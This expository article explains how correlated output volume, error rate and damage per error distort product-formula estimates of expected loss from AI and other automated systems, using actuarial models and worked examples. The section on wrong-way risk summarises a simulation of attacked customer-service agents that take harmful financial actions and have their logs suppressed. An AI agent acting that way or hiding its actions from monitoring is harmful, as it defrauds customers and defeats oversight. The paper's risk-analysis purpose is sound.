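# Risk aggregation when error rate, output volume and loss severity depend on one another

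## The product formula and when it holds

The expected loss from an automated system is the damage its errors cause on average over a given period, such as a day or a year. Operators and researchers often estimate it by multiplying the number of outputs by the error rate and the damage per error. If a system produces 1,000,000 outputs a day, errs in 0.1% of them and causes $10 of damage per error, it makes 1,000 errors on an average day, and the estimated loss is $10,000 a day.

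The product formula is attractive partly because its three numbers can come from different places. Server logs supply the volume, a test set supplies the error rate, and a claims department or a court database supplies the damage. But averaging each number separately loses any information about whether all three were high on the same days. A faulty update can raise both the error rate and the damage per error, and may do so in the week when traffic peaks. The result is also a single average, which is the same for a system that does $10,000 of damage every day and for one that does none for years and then $10 million worth in an afternoon.

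### Terms

Output volume, N, is the number of answers, decisions or actions that a system produces in a period. The error rate, p, is the probability that an output is wrong in a way that can cause damage. Severity, L, is the damage caused by one error, in money or another stated unit. Total loss, S, is the sum of the damage from all errors in the period. With E[ ] for "the expected value of", the product formula is

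E[S] = E[N] × E[p] × E[L],

with each average on the right taken separately.

Five statistical terms recur in discussions of the formula. Most are easiest to understand using the example of a system that does no damage on 999 days out of 1,000 and $10 million of damage on the remaining day.

- The expected value is the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes. Here it is 0.001 × $10 million, or $10,000 a day.
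- Variance is the average squared distance from the expected value. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in dollars again: about $316,000 here, more than thirty times the expected loss.
- Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 to 1. If two outputs each have a 0.1% chance of error and their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), both are wrong one time in a million. If they always fail together (ρ = 1), both are wrong one time in a thousand. At ρ = 0.1 the figure is already about one in ten thousand.
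- Value at risk is a loss level that the actual loss exceeds with only a stated small probability. At 1% it is zero for this system, since a loss of any size has a probability of only 0.1%.
- Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst stated share of cases. One in ten of the worst 1% of days brings the $10 million loss, so the expected shortfall at 1% is $1 million.

Value at risk does not depend on the size of losses beyond its cut-off, so it can be zero for a system that could lose $10 million in a day.

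### Two current uses in AI safety

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use the product to put the danger thresholds of different AI companies on a common scale. For each route of cyberattack, they multiply the expected number of attempts a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the expected harm per success. They add up the results, subtract the harm that the same routes would cause without AI, and scale the difference by how freely a developer releases the model. The calculation starts from an estimate of $500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year in expected harm. Apart from the estimate of cybercrime damage, most of the inputs are provisional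 values they chose themselves, and they present the result as an illustration.

The volume term, N, counts "independent attack attempts". In the paper's central calculation, AI raises N and, for all but the most advanced attackers, the chance of success, p, while harm per success stays fixed. The paper's more general equation lets all three change. Anterola and colleagues also describe a link that their numbers leave out. Once attacks run autonomously at machine speed, volume may depend on the AI's capabilities rather than the number of attackers, in which case greater capability would raise N and p together.

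The stages of an attack can also depend on one another, which affects the overall success probability. Multiplying the stage probabilities is exact if each one is conditional on success at the earlier stages. The paper defines them that way, but says that its cyber figures do not distinguish attackers by skill and neglect correlation across stages. This can change the result a lot. Suppose that half of all attackers pass each of two stages with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The average pass rate at each stage is 0.5, and 0.5 × 0.5 gives 25%. The true success rate is 41%, because the attackers who reach the second stage are mostly the skilled ones. For biological weapons, the paper avoids this problem by conditioning each stage on the attacker's level, but it does not give a number for expected casualties.

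Two more simplifications affect the cyber total. The model adds the attack routes as if they were separate, although credentials stolen on one route can enable ransomware on another. It also calculates with single values rather than ranges, which the authors leave for later work to simulate.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes multiplying the failure rate on a benchmark by the prevalence of the dangerous request in real use and by the severity of the outcome. Of the 210 safety benchmarks it reviews, 79% rely on pass or fail rates, and only 36 distinguish levels of severity. Prevalence alone makes a considerable difference to the result. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, refused 80.6% of test prompts for sexual content and 84.8% of those on violence and extremism, but estimated exposure per query is about ten times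 higher for sexual content because users ask for it far more often.

Their worked example is copyright liability on a platform with about 3.65 million queries a year:

- About 1% of queries follow a known jailbreak pattern, meaning a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards.
- GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, fails on 0.6% of copyright requests that use such patterns.
- About 0.2% of alleged infringements lead to a lawsuit.
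- The loss per case is $31,591.

Rounded to powers of ten, the product is $10,000 a year. The unrounded inputs give about 0.44 lawsuits and $14,000 a year, so in most years the platform would pay nothing.

Yu and colleagues make every factor conditional on the step before it, so the product is exact however the factors depend on one another. But they estimate several of the factors from more general data. No reliable figure exists for the share of jailbreak prompts that concern copyright, so they use the overall jailbreak rate in place of the combined term. They calculate the lawsuit rate by dividing 3,944 federal copyright cases a year by roughly 2 million takedown notices of all kinds, and they take the awards from 202 American cases between 2011 and 2020. Using a general rate where the formula requires a conditional one assumes independence at that step. Here, that means assuming that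 a chatbot's infringements reach court as often as anyone else's and lead to awards as large.

The $31,591 severity figure is a separate problem because it is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to the largest awards. The formula needs the ordinary average. Yu and colleagues put the award two standard deviations above the mean at $2.9 million. If awards follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on the logarithmic scale), that spread implies an ordinary average of about $405,000, which raises the yearly estimate from $14,000 to nearly $180,000. Yu and colleagues intended to show typical severity and leave out rare, catastrophic awards, but an expected loss has to include them. They also warn that twice the failure rate on extremism prompts may produce far more than twice the harm, but their product has no term for this link between p and L.

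Researchers disagree about whether to multiply such factors at all. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors in one universal formula would obscure differences between the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Yu and colleagues reply to a similar objection, that AI failures arise from complex social interactions rather than the random failure of components. They point out that nuclear and aviation engineers face the same difficulty and still use approximate probabilities to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest contributors, adding safety factors on top. This is a fair defence of the method where the factors are only loosely linked, but it is weaker in the copyright example. There, increasing daily users from a thousand to a million raises the estimate about a thousandfold, and an award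 of $2.9 million raises it about ninetyfold. If large platforms also attract the largest claims, the two increases multiply and the estimate rises by nearly five orders of magnitude.

### The actuaries' collective risk model

Insurers estimate the same kind of sum, and *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an actuarial textbook, describes two models for it. The individual risk model adds up the losses on a fixed number of contracts, most of which produce no loss. An AI system with a known output volume fits this model if each output counts as a contract.

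An exercise in the online version, *Chapter 7 Aggregate Loss Models*, has 300 fire policies. One hundred of them pay up to $400 and have a 5% chance of a claim; the other 200 pay up to $300 and have a 6% chance. Claim sizes are spread evenly between zero and the maximum, so they average $200 and $150. The expected total is 100 × 0.05 × $200 plus 200 × 0.06 × $150, which is $2,800. The exercise assumes that claims occur independently, but the expected total doesn't depend on that assumption. If fires spread from house to house, it would still be $2,800, provided that each house kept the same chance of a claim and the same average claim. The standard deviation would no longer be about $775, because that figure assumes independence.

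The collective risk model starts from the losses themselves. Let K be the number of errors in a period that cause a loss. (Actuaries write N for this count, a letter that already stands for output volume.) The total is then

S = L₁ + L₂ + … + L_K,

in which both the number of terms and their sizes are random. The model rests on two assumptions. Given the number of losses, their sizes are independent draws from a single distribution, and that distribution is the same whatever the number.

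If the count K is k, the expected total is k × μ, where μ is the average size of a loss. Averaging over all possible counts gives E[S] = E[K] × μ, where S is the total loss. With a fixed volume N and an error rate p, the average count is N × p, so the expected total is N × p × μ, which is the product formula.

The first step of the derivation uses the condition, since the average size has to be μ whether a day has ten errors or ten thousand. The derivation does not require the sizes to be independent of one another. The variance formula, σ²E[K] + μ²Var(K), where σ² is the variance of a single loss, needs both assumptions. In the opening example every error costs exactly $10, so σ² is zero and only the count varies. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 32 for the count and about $316 for the daily loss.

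Real insurance data often violate the condition. *Collective risk models with FGM dependence* (2022) reports that researchers have begun to challenge it on empirical grounds (FGM is a simple family of formulas for linking random variables). Blier-Wong (2026), in *Severity estimation in dependent collective risk models*, reports that claim counts and claim sizes typically move in opposite directions, and that claims under the same policy tend to be large or small together.

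Blier-Wong also shows that multiplying average claim count by average claim size still gives the correct average total when the two are linked, provided the analyst averages size over all claims. In a sample of five simulated policies, two have no claims, one has a claim of 17.96, one has claims of 18.50 and 94.51, and one has claims of 67.71 and 94.44. The policies average one claim each and the five claims average 58.62, so the product is 58.62, which equals the average total per policy. Averaging the claims within each policy first, and then across the three policies that had any, gives 51.85, which is 12% too low. This method gives too little weight to the policies with more claims, which also have larger claims in this sample. In a simulation of a million policies with a modest positive link between count and size, the average observed claim was about 25% above the mean of the underlying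 severity distribution.

So an operator with a complete log of errors and their costs can multiply the average count by the average cost per logged error to get the past mean loss, even if error rate, output volume and severity depend on one another. The two AI safety papers had no such log. Their volumes, success rates and severities come from separate sources, so no choice of average can recover how these quantities depend on one another.

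### Dependence between outputs and dependence between factors

Outputs depend on one another when an error in one makes errors in others more likely. Outputs from copies of the same model are an obvious candidate. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the outputs of parallel instances "need not be independent", and that deployments sharing a model, data or infrastructure may share its weaknesses. The factors N, p and L depend on one another when they tend to be high or low in the same periods or cases.

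When volume is fixed and every error costs the same, dependence between outputs can change the spread of losses but not the expected loss. Each of the million outputs in the opening example has an expected loss of 0.001 × $10, or one cent. Expected values add whether or not the outputs fail together, so the expected total is always $10,000 a day. If errors are independent, the daily loss is within about $1,000 of that figure on nearly every day. Suppose instead that all errors come from one fault, which occurs on one day in a thousand and spoils every output that day. Each output still has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and the expected loss is still $10,000 a day, but the actual loss is zero on 999 days and $10 million on the other.

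Dependence between factors can change the expected loss itself. Suppose that half of all days are quiet, with 500,000 outputs and an error rate of 0.05%, and half are busy, with 1,500,000 outputs and an error rate of 0.15%. The daily averages are still 1,000,000 outputs and 0.1%, so the product formula gives $10,000. But the expected loss is $2,500 on a quiet day and $22,500 on a busy day, which averages $12,500. If the two error rates were swapped, the average would be $7,500. Both results hold even if errors within a day are independent of one another.

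A shared fault can widen the spread of losses without raising the expected loss, but this depends on damage per error staying constant. If a thousand simultaneous errors overwhelm the staff who would otherwise reverse them, each error does more damage than it would alone, so the shared fault raises the expected loss too.

Both kinds of dependence matter for the $67.9 billion estimate for cyberattacks. California's SB-53, one of the laws that Anterola and colleagues use as a benchmark, concerns single incidents that cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. About 73% of their yearly total comes from low-skill attackers and consists mostly of small events, and they caution that the total does not imply any single incident of that size. Estimating the chance of one would require knowing how often thousands of attacks exploit the same flaw on the same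 day, which is dependence between outputs. The total itself could be wrong if the AI capability that raises the number of attacks also raises the damage from each successful one.

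## Expected loss when volume, error rate and damage move together

On any one day, a system with output volume N, error rate p and damage per error L has an expected loss of N × p × L. All three change from day to day, so the long-run expected loss is the average of that daily product, E[NpL]. The difference between E[NpL] and the product of the three averages can be calculated exactly, using only those averages and a few measures of how the factors vary together.

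### The exact expansion

The main measure is covariance. To find the covariance of N and p, an analyst multiplies each day's deviation of N from its average by that day's deviation of p from its average, then averages the products over all days. Covariance is positive if high volume and high error rates tend to fall on the same days, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Correlation is covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

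For two factors, the average of the product is the product of the averages plus the covariance:

E[Np] = E[N]E[p] + Cov(N, p).

Bohrnstedt and Goldberger (1969), in *On the Exact Covariance of Products of Random Variables*, derive this rule and also a formula for the covariance between a product and another quantity. The three-factor case needs both. Treating the number of errors, Np, as a single quantity gives E[NpL] = E[Np]E[L] + Cov(Np, L), and expanding each part gives

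E[NpL] = E[N]E[p]E[L] + E[N]Cov(p, L) + E[p]Cov(N, L) + E[L]Cov(N, p) + E[(N − E[N])(p − E[p])(L − E[L])].

The product formula includes only the first term of the expected loss, E[N]E[p]E[L]. Each pair of factors adds its covariance times the average of the remaining factor. The final term, the three-way central moment, is the average product of all three factors' deviations from their averages. This expansion holds for distributions of any shape, as long as the averages are finite.

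The three-way term can matter even when no two factors are correlated. Suppose each factor is always either 50% above or 50% below its average. On any day, either exactly one factor is high or all three are, and the four possible patterns are equally likely. Each pair of factors is then independent, so all three covariances are zero. The expected loss is still 12.5% above the product of the averages, because all three factors are high on one day in four.

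The product formula holds under a weaker condition than full independence. Bohrnstedt and Goldberger define this condition, expectation-independence, as the average of one quantity being the same at every value of another. The formula is exact if the average error rate is the same at every volume, and the average damage per error is the same at every combination of volume and error rate. The spread of damage can still change. If errors always cost $10 on quiet days but cost either nothing or $20 with equal chance on busy days, the expected loss is the same as if every error cost $10. The actuaries' collective risk model rules out even this change in spread.

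### A worked example

Suppose 95% of days are ordinary, with 1 million outputs, an error rate of 0.1% and damage of $10 per error. The other 5% are bad days, with 2 million outputs, an error rate of 1% and damage of $50 per error. An ordinary day has 1,000 errors and $10,000 of damage, while a bad day has 20,000 errors and $1 million of damage. The expected loss is 0.95 × $10,000 + 0.05 × $1,000,000, or $59,500 a day, and bad days account for 84% of it.

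The separate daily averages are 1.05 million outputs, an error rate of 0.145% and damage of $12 per error. Their product is $18,270, less than a third of the true figure. The expansion accounts for the whole difference:

| Term | Dollars a day |
|---|---:|
| Product of the three averages | 18,270 |
| Error rate and damage: E[N]Cov(p, L) | 17,955 |
| Volume and error rate: E[L]Cov(N, p) | 5,130 |
| Volume and damage: E[p]Cov(N, L) | 2,755 |
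| Three-way central moment | 15,390 |
| Expected loss | 59,500 |

The pairwise term for error rate and damage is the largest because these two factors vary most relative to their averages. On a bad day, the error rate rises tenfold and damage per error fivefold, while volume doubles. Even if volume stayed at 1.05 million every day, the expected loss would be $36,225, nearly twice what the product formula gives.

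The three-way term is almost as large. An analyst who measured all three covariances correctly but left out this term would get $44,110, which is 26% too low. Bohrnstedt and Goldberger point out that third moments vanish when the variables follow a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in several dimensions, so an analyst who assumes that distribution drops the term without noticing. The term is large here because bad days are rare and far from the average.

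How much the product understates the expected loss depends on how often the bad days occur. The next table changes only the frequency of the two kinds of day.

| Share of bad days | Expected loss | Product formula | True figure ÷ product | Share of loss from bad days |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | $10,990 | $10,140 | 1.08 | 9% |
| 1% | $19,900 | $11,449 | 1.74 | 50% |
| 5% | $59,500 | $18,270 | 3.26 | 84% |
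| 10% | $109,000 | $29,260 | 3.73 | 92% |
| 50% | $505,000 | $247,500 | 2.04 | 99% |

The product of the averages is least accurate when about one day in nine is bad. If nearly all days are good, or nearly all are bad, the factors hardly vary and the product is close to the true average loss. With one bad day in a thousand, it is only 8% too low, but the operator would still lose $1 million in a day about once every three years.

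### Factors that vary by multiples

Calculating with two kinds of day is easy, but the factors may vary continuously. The lognormal distribution is a convenient model for that case. It assumes that the natural logarithm of each factor follows a normal distribution. If the logarithm has mean m and standard deviation s, the factor has mean exp(m + s²/2).

The logarithm of NpL is the sum of the three logarithms. Its variance is therefore the sum of their variances plus twice the sum of their covariances. Dividing the average of NpL by the product of the three averages cancels everything except the covariances:

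E[NpL] ÷ (E[N]E[p]E[L]) = exp[Cov(ln N, ln p) + Cov(ln N, ln L) + Cov(ln p, ln L)].

If the logarithms of volume, error rate and damage each have a standard deviation of 1, each quantity falls within a factor of 2.7 of its median on about two-thirds of days. If every pair of logarithms also has a correlation of 0.5, the three covariances add up to 1.5 and the true expected loss is exp(1.5), or about 4.5, times the product of the three means. The corresponding correlation between the quantities themselves is 0.38, which an analyst might dismiss as moderate. If the correlations between the logarithms are −0.3 instead, the covariances add up to −0.9 and the true expected loss is 0.41 times the product, so the product formula overstates it by a factor of about 2.5.

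Volume, error rate and damage can all rise and fall together, but they cannot each move against the other two. If volume moves against both the error rate and damage, those two tend to move together. If all three pairs share the same correlation, it can range from −0.5, which gives a correction of 0.22, to 1, which gives a correction of 20. Dependence among the three factors can therefore raise the expected loss much more than it can lower it.

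The spread matters as much as the correlation, because each covariance is the correlation times two standard deviations. With correlations of 0.5, halving the standard deviations from 1 to 0.5 cuts the correction from 4.5 to 1.45. Raising them to 2 gives a correction of about 400, but this figure isn't credible for an error rate with a median of 0.1%, because most of it would come from days on which the model puts the error rate above 100%. The formula suits small error rates and moderate spreads.

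The shortfall is even larger if an analyst uses typical values, such as medians, instead of averages. With a log standard deviation of 1, each factor's average is 1.65 times its median, so the product of the three averages is 4.5 times the product of the medians. If the factors also have correlations of 0.5, the expected loss is 20 times the product of the medians. Yu and colleagues used a typical value for severity in their copyright estimate.

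### Averages from different populations

Multiplication is not itself the mistake in the worked example. The $12 figure averages the cost of an error over days, so it gives every day equal weight. But a bad day has twenty times as many errors as an ordinary one, and an average over errors would count it twenty times as heavily. With the right weights, the product is exact however strongly the factors depend on one another:

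E[NpL] = E[N] × (E[Np] ÷ E[N]) × (E[NpL] ÷ E[Np]).

The middle factor is the volume-weighted error rate, which is total errors divided by total outputs. In the example, 1,950 errors a day divided by 1.05 million outputs is 0.186%. The last factor is the error-weighted damage, which is total damage divided by total errors. Here, $59,500 divided by 1,950 is $30.51. Multiplying the 1.05 million outputs by these two factors gives $59,500, apart from rounding.

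The average error rate and the average damage per error both need correcting. Weighting the error rate by volume but leaving damage at $12 per error gives an expected loss of $23,400. Raising damage to $30.51 but leaving the error rate uncorrected gives about $46,500. The bad days are 5% of days but account for 9.5% of outputs, 51% of errors and 84% of the damage.

Without complete logs, an operator or insurer has to take the factors from different sources. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, calculates expected loss as severity times probability times usage. It bases severity partly on records of AI incidents, which are scarce, and suggests extrapolating from the cost of similar incidents that did not involve AI. It bases probability on performance evaluations, which measure how often a system fails in expected conditions. Usage would ideally be measured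 directly, for example by counting the requests that software sends to the model.

Each of these sources is reasonable for its own factor, but they may not describe the same events. An evaluation in expected conditions measures roughly the error rate on the example's ordinary days. If the severity figure also comes from ordinary days, the insurer multiplies 1.05 million by 0.1% and $10 and gets $10,500, about 18% of the true expected loss, even if the usage figure is accurate. The proposal warns that industry-wide actuarial tables would average away the differences between AI systems, which is another case of taking a factor from the wrong population.

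The mismatch can arise even if every day is identical. Suppose that 99% of a million daily requests are routine, with an error rate of 0.05% and damage of $5 per error, and 1% are complicated, with an error rate of 5% and damage of $500. The average error rate over requests is about 0.1%. If the operator asks experts what an error would cost on a random sample of requests, the average answer is about $10. These are the figures from the opening example, and multiplying them by the daily volume again gives about $10,000 a day. But routine requests produce 495 errors and $2,475 of damage, while complicated ones produce 500 errors and $250,000 of damage, so the expected loss is over $252,000 a day. Daily records of volume, error rate and cost would show no covariance, because error rate and damage rise together across requests, not across days.

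### Conditional formulas and what they assume

Another way to keep the populations aligned is to condition each factor on the step before it, as Yu and colleagues did. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, do this for the expected loss per decision:

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[L | H].

F is a failure, H is harm, L is severity and A is the level of automation, from 0 to 1. The vertical bar means "given". The middle factor is the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level A, for instance because nobody stops the system from acting on a wrong output. Srivastava and Sah assume that harm requires a failure and that the probability of failure does not depend on automation.

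In an invented example, a lender processes 1,000 credit applications a month, the system fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With high automation, 85% of failures go through, and the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. With human review, 15% go through, and the expected loss is $225,000. Volume, failure rate and severity are the same in both cases, so the entire difference comes from review.

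Srivastava and Sah list several reasons why this may not hold. Automated systems may handle more decisions and so meet more unusual cases, which would raise both N and p. They may also be tested more rigorously, which would lower p. Srivastava and Sah leave open whether organisations choose higher-stakes work for more automated systems, which would raise L. If automation doubled the lender's volume to 2,000 and raised the failure rate to 4%, the expected loss would be $3.4 million a month, and automation would multiply the loss by 15 rather than by less than 6.

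Srivastava and Sah's case study has a similar problem, because it estimates a failure probability from one release that is known to have failed. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release reactivated old code. Srivastava and Sah treat this loss as the expected loss, take 0.9 as the chance that a failure leads to harm and $500 million as the severity, and solve for a failure probability of about 0.98 per release. If that were the firm's usual failure rate, it would have lost a similar amount at almost every release. The estimate therefore overstates the risk of releases in general.

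Srivastava and Sah also acknowledge that high automation may have discouraged Knight from testing its software thoroughly. On their figures, lower automation would cut the expected loss to $74 million if the failure probability stayed at 0.98, and better testing alone would cut it to $45 million. If lower automation also led to better testing, the expected loss would be $7.5 million. Assuming independence would then overstate the expected loss under lower automation about tenfold.

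Srivastava's later framework drops the assumption. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, writes the expected loss from failures as

E[Loss | A] = P(F | A) × P(H | F, A) × E[L | H, F, A].

Here A stands for the whole configured system, meaning the model and its prompts, tools, permissions, safeguards and setting. The failure rate and severity can now change with the configuration. The older formula gives the same answer if every number comes from a single system. The two formulas differ when an organisation compares configurations, or measures the failure rate in one and the damage in another. R-BED also has separate formulas for harm that occurs without any failure, such as misuse.

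Srivastava requires a unit and a denominator for every rate and loss. Decisions the AI influenced, decisions affected by a failure and decisions that ended in harm are separate populations. In the two-kinds-of-day example, the average damage is $30.51 per error but less than six cents per output, and confusing the two would change the estimate by a factor of more than 500. The formula applies to a single request, session or decision. To get a daily total, an operator has to multiply by volume and use a rate averaged over requests rather than days.

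Conditioning becomes difficult when a safeguard stops only some failures. R-BED multiplies the probabilities that a monitor detects a failure, that someone intervenes in time and that the intervention works. If the product is 0.8, the simplest estimate is that harm falls by 80%. Srivastava states that this estimate requires, among other things, that the remaining failures are as likely to cause harm as failures were before the safeguard was added.

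Suppose one failure in ten would cause harm, and the monitoring chain stops 85% of the harmless failures but only 35% of the harmful ones. It stops 80% of failures overall, so multiplying the averages (10% × 20%) gives an estimate that 2% of failures cause harm. The true figure is 6.5%, because 65% of the harmful failures get through. If the chain instead stops a larger share of harmful failures than of harmless ones, the estimate is too high.

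Both papers are theoretical. Srivastava and Sah leave it to later work to test whether failure rates change with automation, and Srivastava reports no empirical validation for any part of R-BED. Dropping the independence assumption removes a possible error from the formula, but an organisation then needs fresh evidence for every factor whenever the configuration changes. Without that evidence, bounds on the loss under unknown dependence may be the best available substitute.

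### Wrong-way risk

In finance, wrong-way risk is the tendency of a bank's exposure to another party to grow as that party becomes less likely to pay, which makes losses worse. For example, a company might sell a bank a put option on the company's own shares, promising to buy them at a fixed price. The promise is worth most after the share price has collapsed, when the company is least able to keep it.

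Better Regulation's *Article 291 Wrong-Way Risk* reproduces the European Union's legal definitions. General wrong-way risk arises when the likelihood of default is positively correlated with general market risk factors. Specific wrong-way risk arises when the nature of the transactions links the exposure to the other party's probability of default, as with the put option.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply the idea to AI agents, which take actions rather than only give answers. They are economists at the Federal Reserve, and the paper is preliminary. Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan as the probability of default, times the share of the money that they would lose, times the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee replace these with three factors for a single agent:

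- The probability of a harmful action in an episode, such as one customer session. If each of T steps carries an independent probability h of harm, this is 1 − (1 − h)^T.
- Severity, which is the size of the harm times the share that cannot be recovered. The recoverable share depends on detecting the action in time and then on reversing it.
- Blast radius, which is how much the action can reach, such as the number of accounts, records or dollars.

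The probability corresponds to p, measured per episode, and severity times blast radius corresponds to L. Nagaraj and Lee argue that one attack can raise all three factors by inducing harmful actions, suppressing the logs that would reveal them and gaining access to more accounts. The expected value of the product is then higher than the product of the expected values. They add that an update from the model's vendor can also move all three factors at once, without an attacker.

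They illustrate the effect with a simulation of 500,000 episodes, in which customer-service agents each take up to 12 consequential steps. An attack triggers in 3% of episodes on average. During an attack, three settings change together:

| Setting | Normal episode | Attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probability of harmful financial action per step | 0.4% | 18% |
| Share of harm recovered | 85% | 25% |
| Blast-radius multiplier | 1.0 | 2.5 |

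The change in the per-step probability raises the chance of at least one harmful action over 12 steps from about 5% to 91%. The simulation also includes irreversible money transfers, which have a median size of $80,000 and become twenty times as likely under attack.

Multiplying the separate averages gives an expected financial loss of $838 per episode with no safeguards in place. The simulated average is $1,775, or 2.1 times as much. The 99.9% value at risk, which is the loss exceeded in one episode in a thousand, is $373,084, or 210 times the simulated average.

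Triggered episodes make up 98% of the worst 1%, or about 4,900 of 5,000 episodes. Roughly one triggered episode in three falls in this group, compared with about one normal episode in 5,000. Nagaraj and Lee also report an expected shortfall of about $166,000 for the worst 1%, which means these episodes account for about 94% of the total expected loss. An operator who estimated the average loss from normal episodes would miss most of it.

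Nagaraj and Lee made the three settings change together, so their simulation shows what such a link would do but is not evidence that the link exists. They chose all the parameters for illustration and warn against reading the results as estimates for a real system. The factor of 2.1 depends on how often attacks happen and how much they change. The argument about attackers is plausible because someone who already controls an agent has an obvious reason to suppress its logs. The paper leaves open how strongly the three factors move together in practice, which would have to be measured.

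A stress test in the same paper shows why moderate changes can matter when they coincide. Nagaraj and Lee started with safeguards that kept every harm within its limit, then worsened one attack setting at a time, and then several together. Some single changes broke only one limit, but a moderate worsening of all the settings at once broke every limit, with harms between 1.5 and 2.3 times the permitted level. Multiplication has the same effect, since three factors that each rise by 30% raise their product by 120%.

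Raising the correlation between attacks on different episodes from 0.55 to 0.80 broke no limit on single episodes. The higher correlation makes attacks more likely to hit many episodes together, which matters for a fleet of agents, but it does not change what an attack does within one episode.

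## Why damage per error varies with the number and kind of errors

A cluster of errors can do more damage than the same errors spread over many days, because repair staff, money or time run out. The average damage can also be lower in a cluster, for instance when most of its errors are trivial. Damage per error also depends on which cases go wrong, and therefore on who sends which cases to the system.

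### Limited repair capacity and limited liability

Suppose staff can deal with up to 5,000 errors a day at $10 each, and every error beyond that costs $100. The system makes 500 errors on 95% of days and 10,500 on the other 5%, an average of 1,000 a day. The loss is $5,000 on an ordinary day and $600,000 on a bad one ($50,000 for the first 5,000 errors and $550,000 for the remaining 5,500). The expected loss is 0.95 × $5,000 + 0.05 × $600,000, or $34,750 a day. If the system made 1,000 errors every day, the loss would be $10,000 a day.

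Dependence between outputs causes the whole increase. In both cases there are a million outputs a day, each with an average error probability of 0.1%. In the second case, however, a shared fault concentrates half of all errors on one day in twenty, which pushes that day's error count past the repair limit.

For other cost rules, let D(K) be the total damage on a day with K errors. If each further error costs at least as much as the one before, D is convex, and Jensen's inequality gives

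E[D(K)] ≥ D(E[K]).

The average damage is then at least as large as the damage on a day with the average number of errors. If each further error does no more damage than the one before, D is concave and the inequality reverses. A liability cap has this effect on the operator's loss. Suppose every error does $10 of damage, but a contract caps the operator's liability at $20,000 a day. On a bad day the errors cause $105,000 of damage and the operator pays $20,000, which brings its expected loss to $5,750 a day. Customers and others bear the remaining expected loss of $4,250 a day.

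| Cost rule | 1,000 errors every day | 500 errors on 95% of days, 10,500 on 5% |
|---|---:|---:|
| $10 per error | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $10 per error up to 5,000, then $100 | $10,000 | $34,750 |
| $10 per error, operator pays at most $20,000 a day | $10,000 | $5,750 |

If the repair limit and the liability cap both apply, clustering raises the total expected damage from $10,000 to $34,750 a day while cutting the operator's share from $10,000 to $5,750. The operator then has no financial reason to prevent clusters, although others lose $29,000 a day because of them. An insurance limit or the operator's bankruptcy can have the same effect as the liability cap.

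Clustering raises the expected loss only if it pushes the number of errors past the limit staff can handle. With 500 errors on 80% of days and 3,000 on the other 20%, the average is still 1,000 and the expected loss is still $10,000. Extra capacity can therefore be worth a lot. If staff could handle 10,000 errors a day at $10 each, a bad day would cost $150,000 and the expected loss would fall from $34,750 to $12,250.

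Errors with a common cause can also be cheaper to repair together. If one script could reverse all 10,500 errors for $30,000, the expected loss would be $6,250 a day. Unlike the liability cap, which moves damage to someone else, this saving reduces the total damage.

### Repair costs after disasters

Natural disasters directly test the repair-capacity argument, because many buildings need the same workers at once. RAND's *Disaster Recovery Creates Its Own Bubble* (2023) argues that the initial $5.5 billion estimate for rebuilding Lahaina, Hawaii, after its wildfire was certain to be too low, partly because large-scale rebuilding drives up costs. Repairing the same damage costs more after a large disaster than after a small one, an effect that insurers and engineers call demand surge.

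Olsen (2012), in *Demand Surge Following Earthquakes*, collects reported cost increases of 20% to 50%. Rebuilding costs rose by 35% after the 1989 earthquake in Newcastle, Australia, and insurers estimated that their claims costs rose by 20% after the 1994 Northridge earthquake in Los Angeles. To account for such increases, commercial catastrophe models usually multiply the loss on each property by a factor between 1.0 and 1.6.

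Labour seems to be the main constraint. Olsen and Porter, in *On the contribution of reconstruction labor wages and material prices* (2011), compared the cost of fixed sets of repairs before and after nine Atlantic hurricane seasons in 52 American cities. Labour costs rose with wind speed and the number of storms nearby, while material costs hardly changed with either. Total repair costs rose or fell by more than 20% only where winds exceeded 50 km/h, and not in every such case.

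In the same data, costs sometimes rose by up to 20% without an intense storm, so the disaster may not explain every increase. Olsen suggests that a disaster may only draw attention to an increase that would have happened anyway.

Kim, Yasar and Shahandashti (2025), in *The Effects of Disasters on Construction Wages*, address this problem by comparing counties that were and were not hit by hurricanes between 2015 and 2019. One quarter after a hurricane, construction wages in the affected counties were 4.7% higher in Louisiana, 4.4% higher in Texas and 1.8% higher in Florida. Wages fell in Louisiana and Texas during the quarter of the hurricane, and three quarters after the hurricane the effect was not significant in any of the three states.

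These effects are much smaller than the 20% to 50% that Olsen collects, but Kim and colleagues average over every county in a declared hurricane disaster, including lightly damaged ones, and use the wages of all construction workers rather than the price of repairs. *Arising from the Ruins*, a study of 9,009 catastrophe regions in the United States between 2002 and 2010, uses prices for reconstruction work and finds wage increases of up to 50%. Large increases therefore seem to occur in some disasters, while the average effect on wages is small and brief.

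That study also finds larger increases when a single event brings more insurance claims. One possible reason is that insurers check each claim less carefully when they have many to settle. After the windstorms Lothar and Martin in 1999, insurers in France did not verify claims below a set amount. After the Northridge earthquake, insurers brought in adjusters from other parts of the country, some of whom may have had no experience of earthquake damage. In these cases the ability to assess damage is scarce, and that shortage can raise the cost per claim even if builders charge the same prices.

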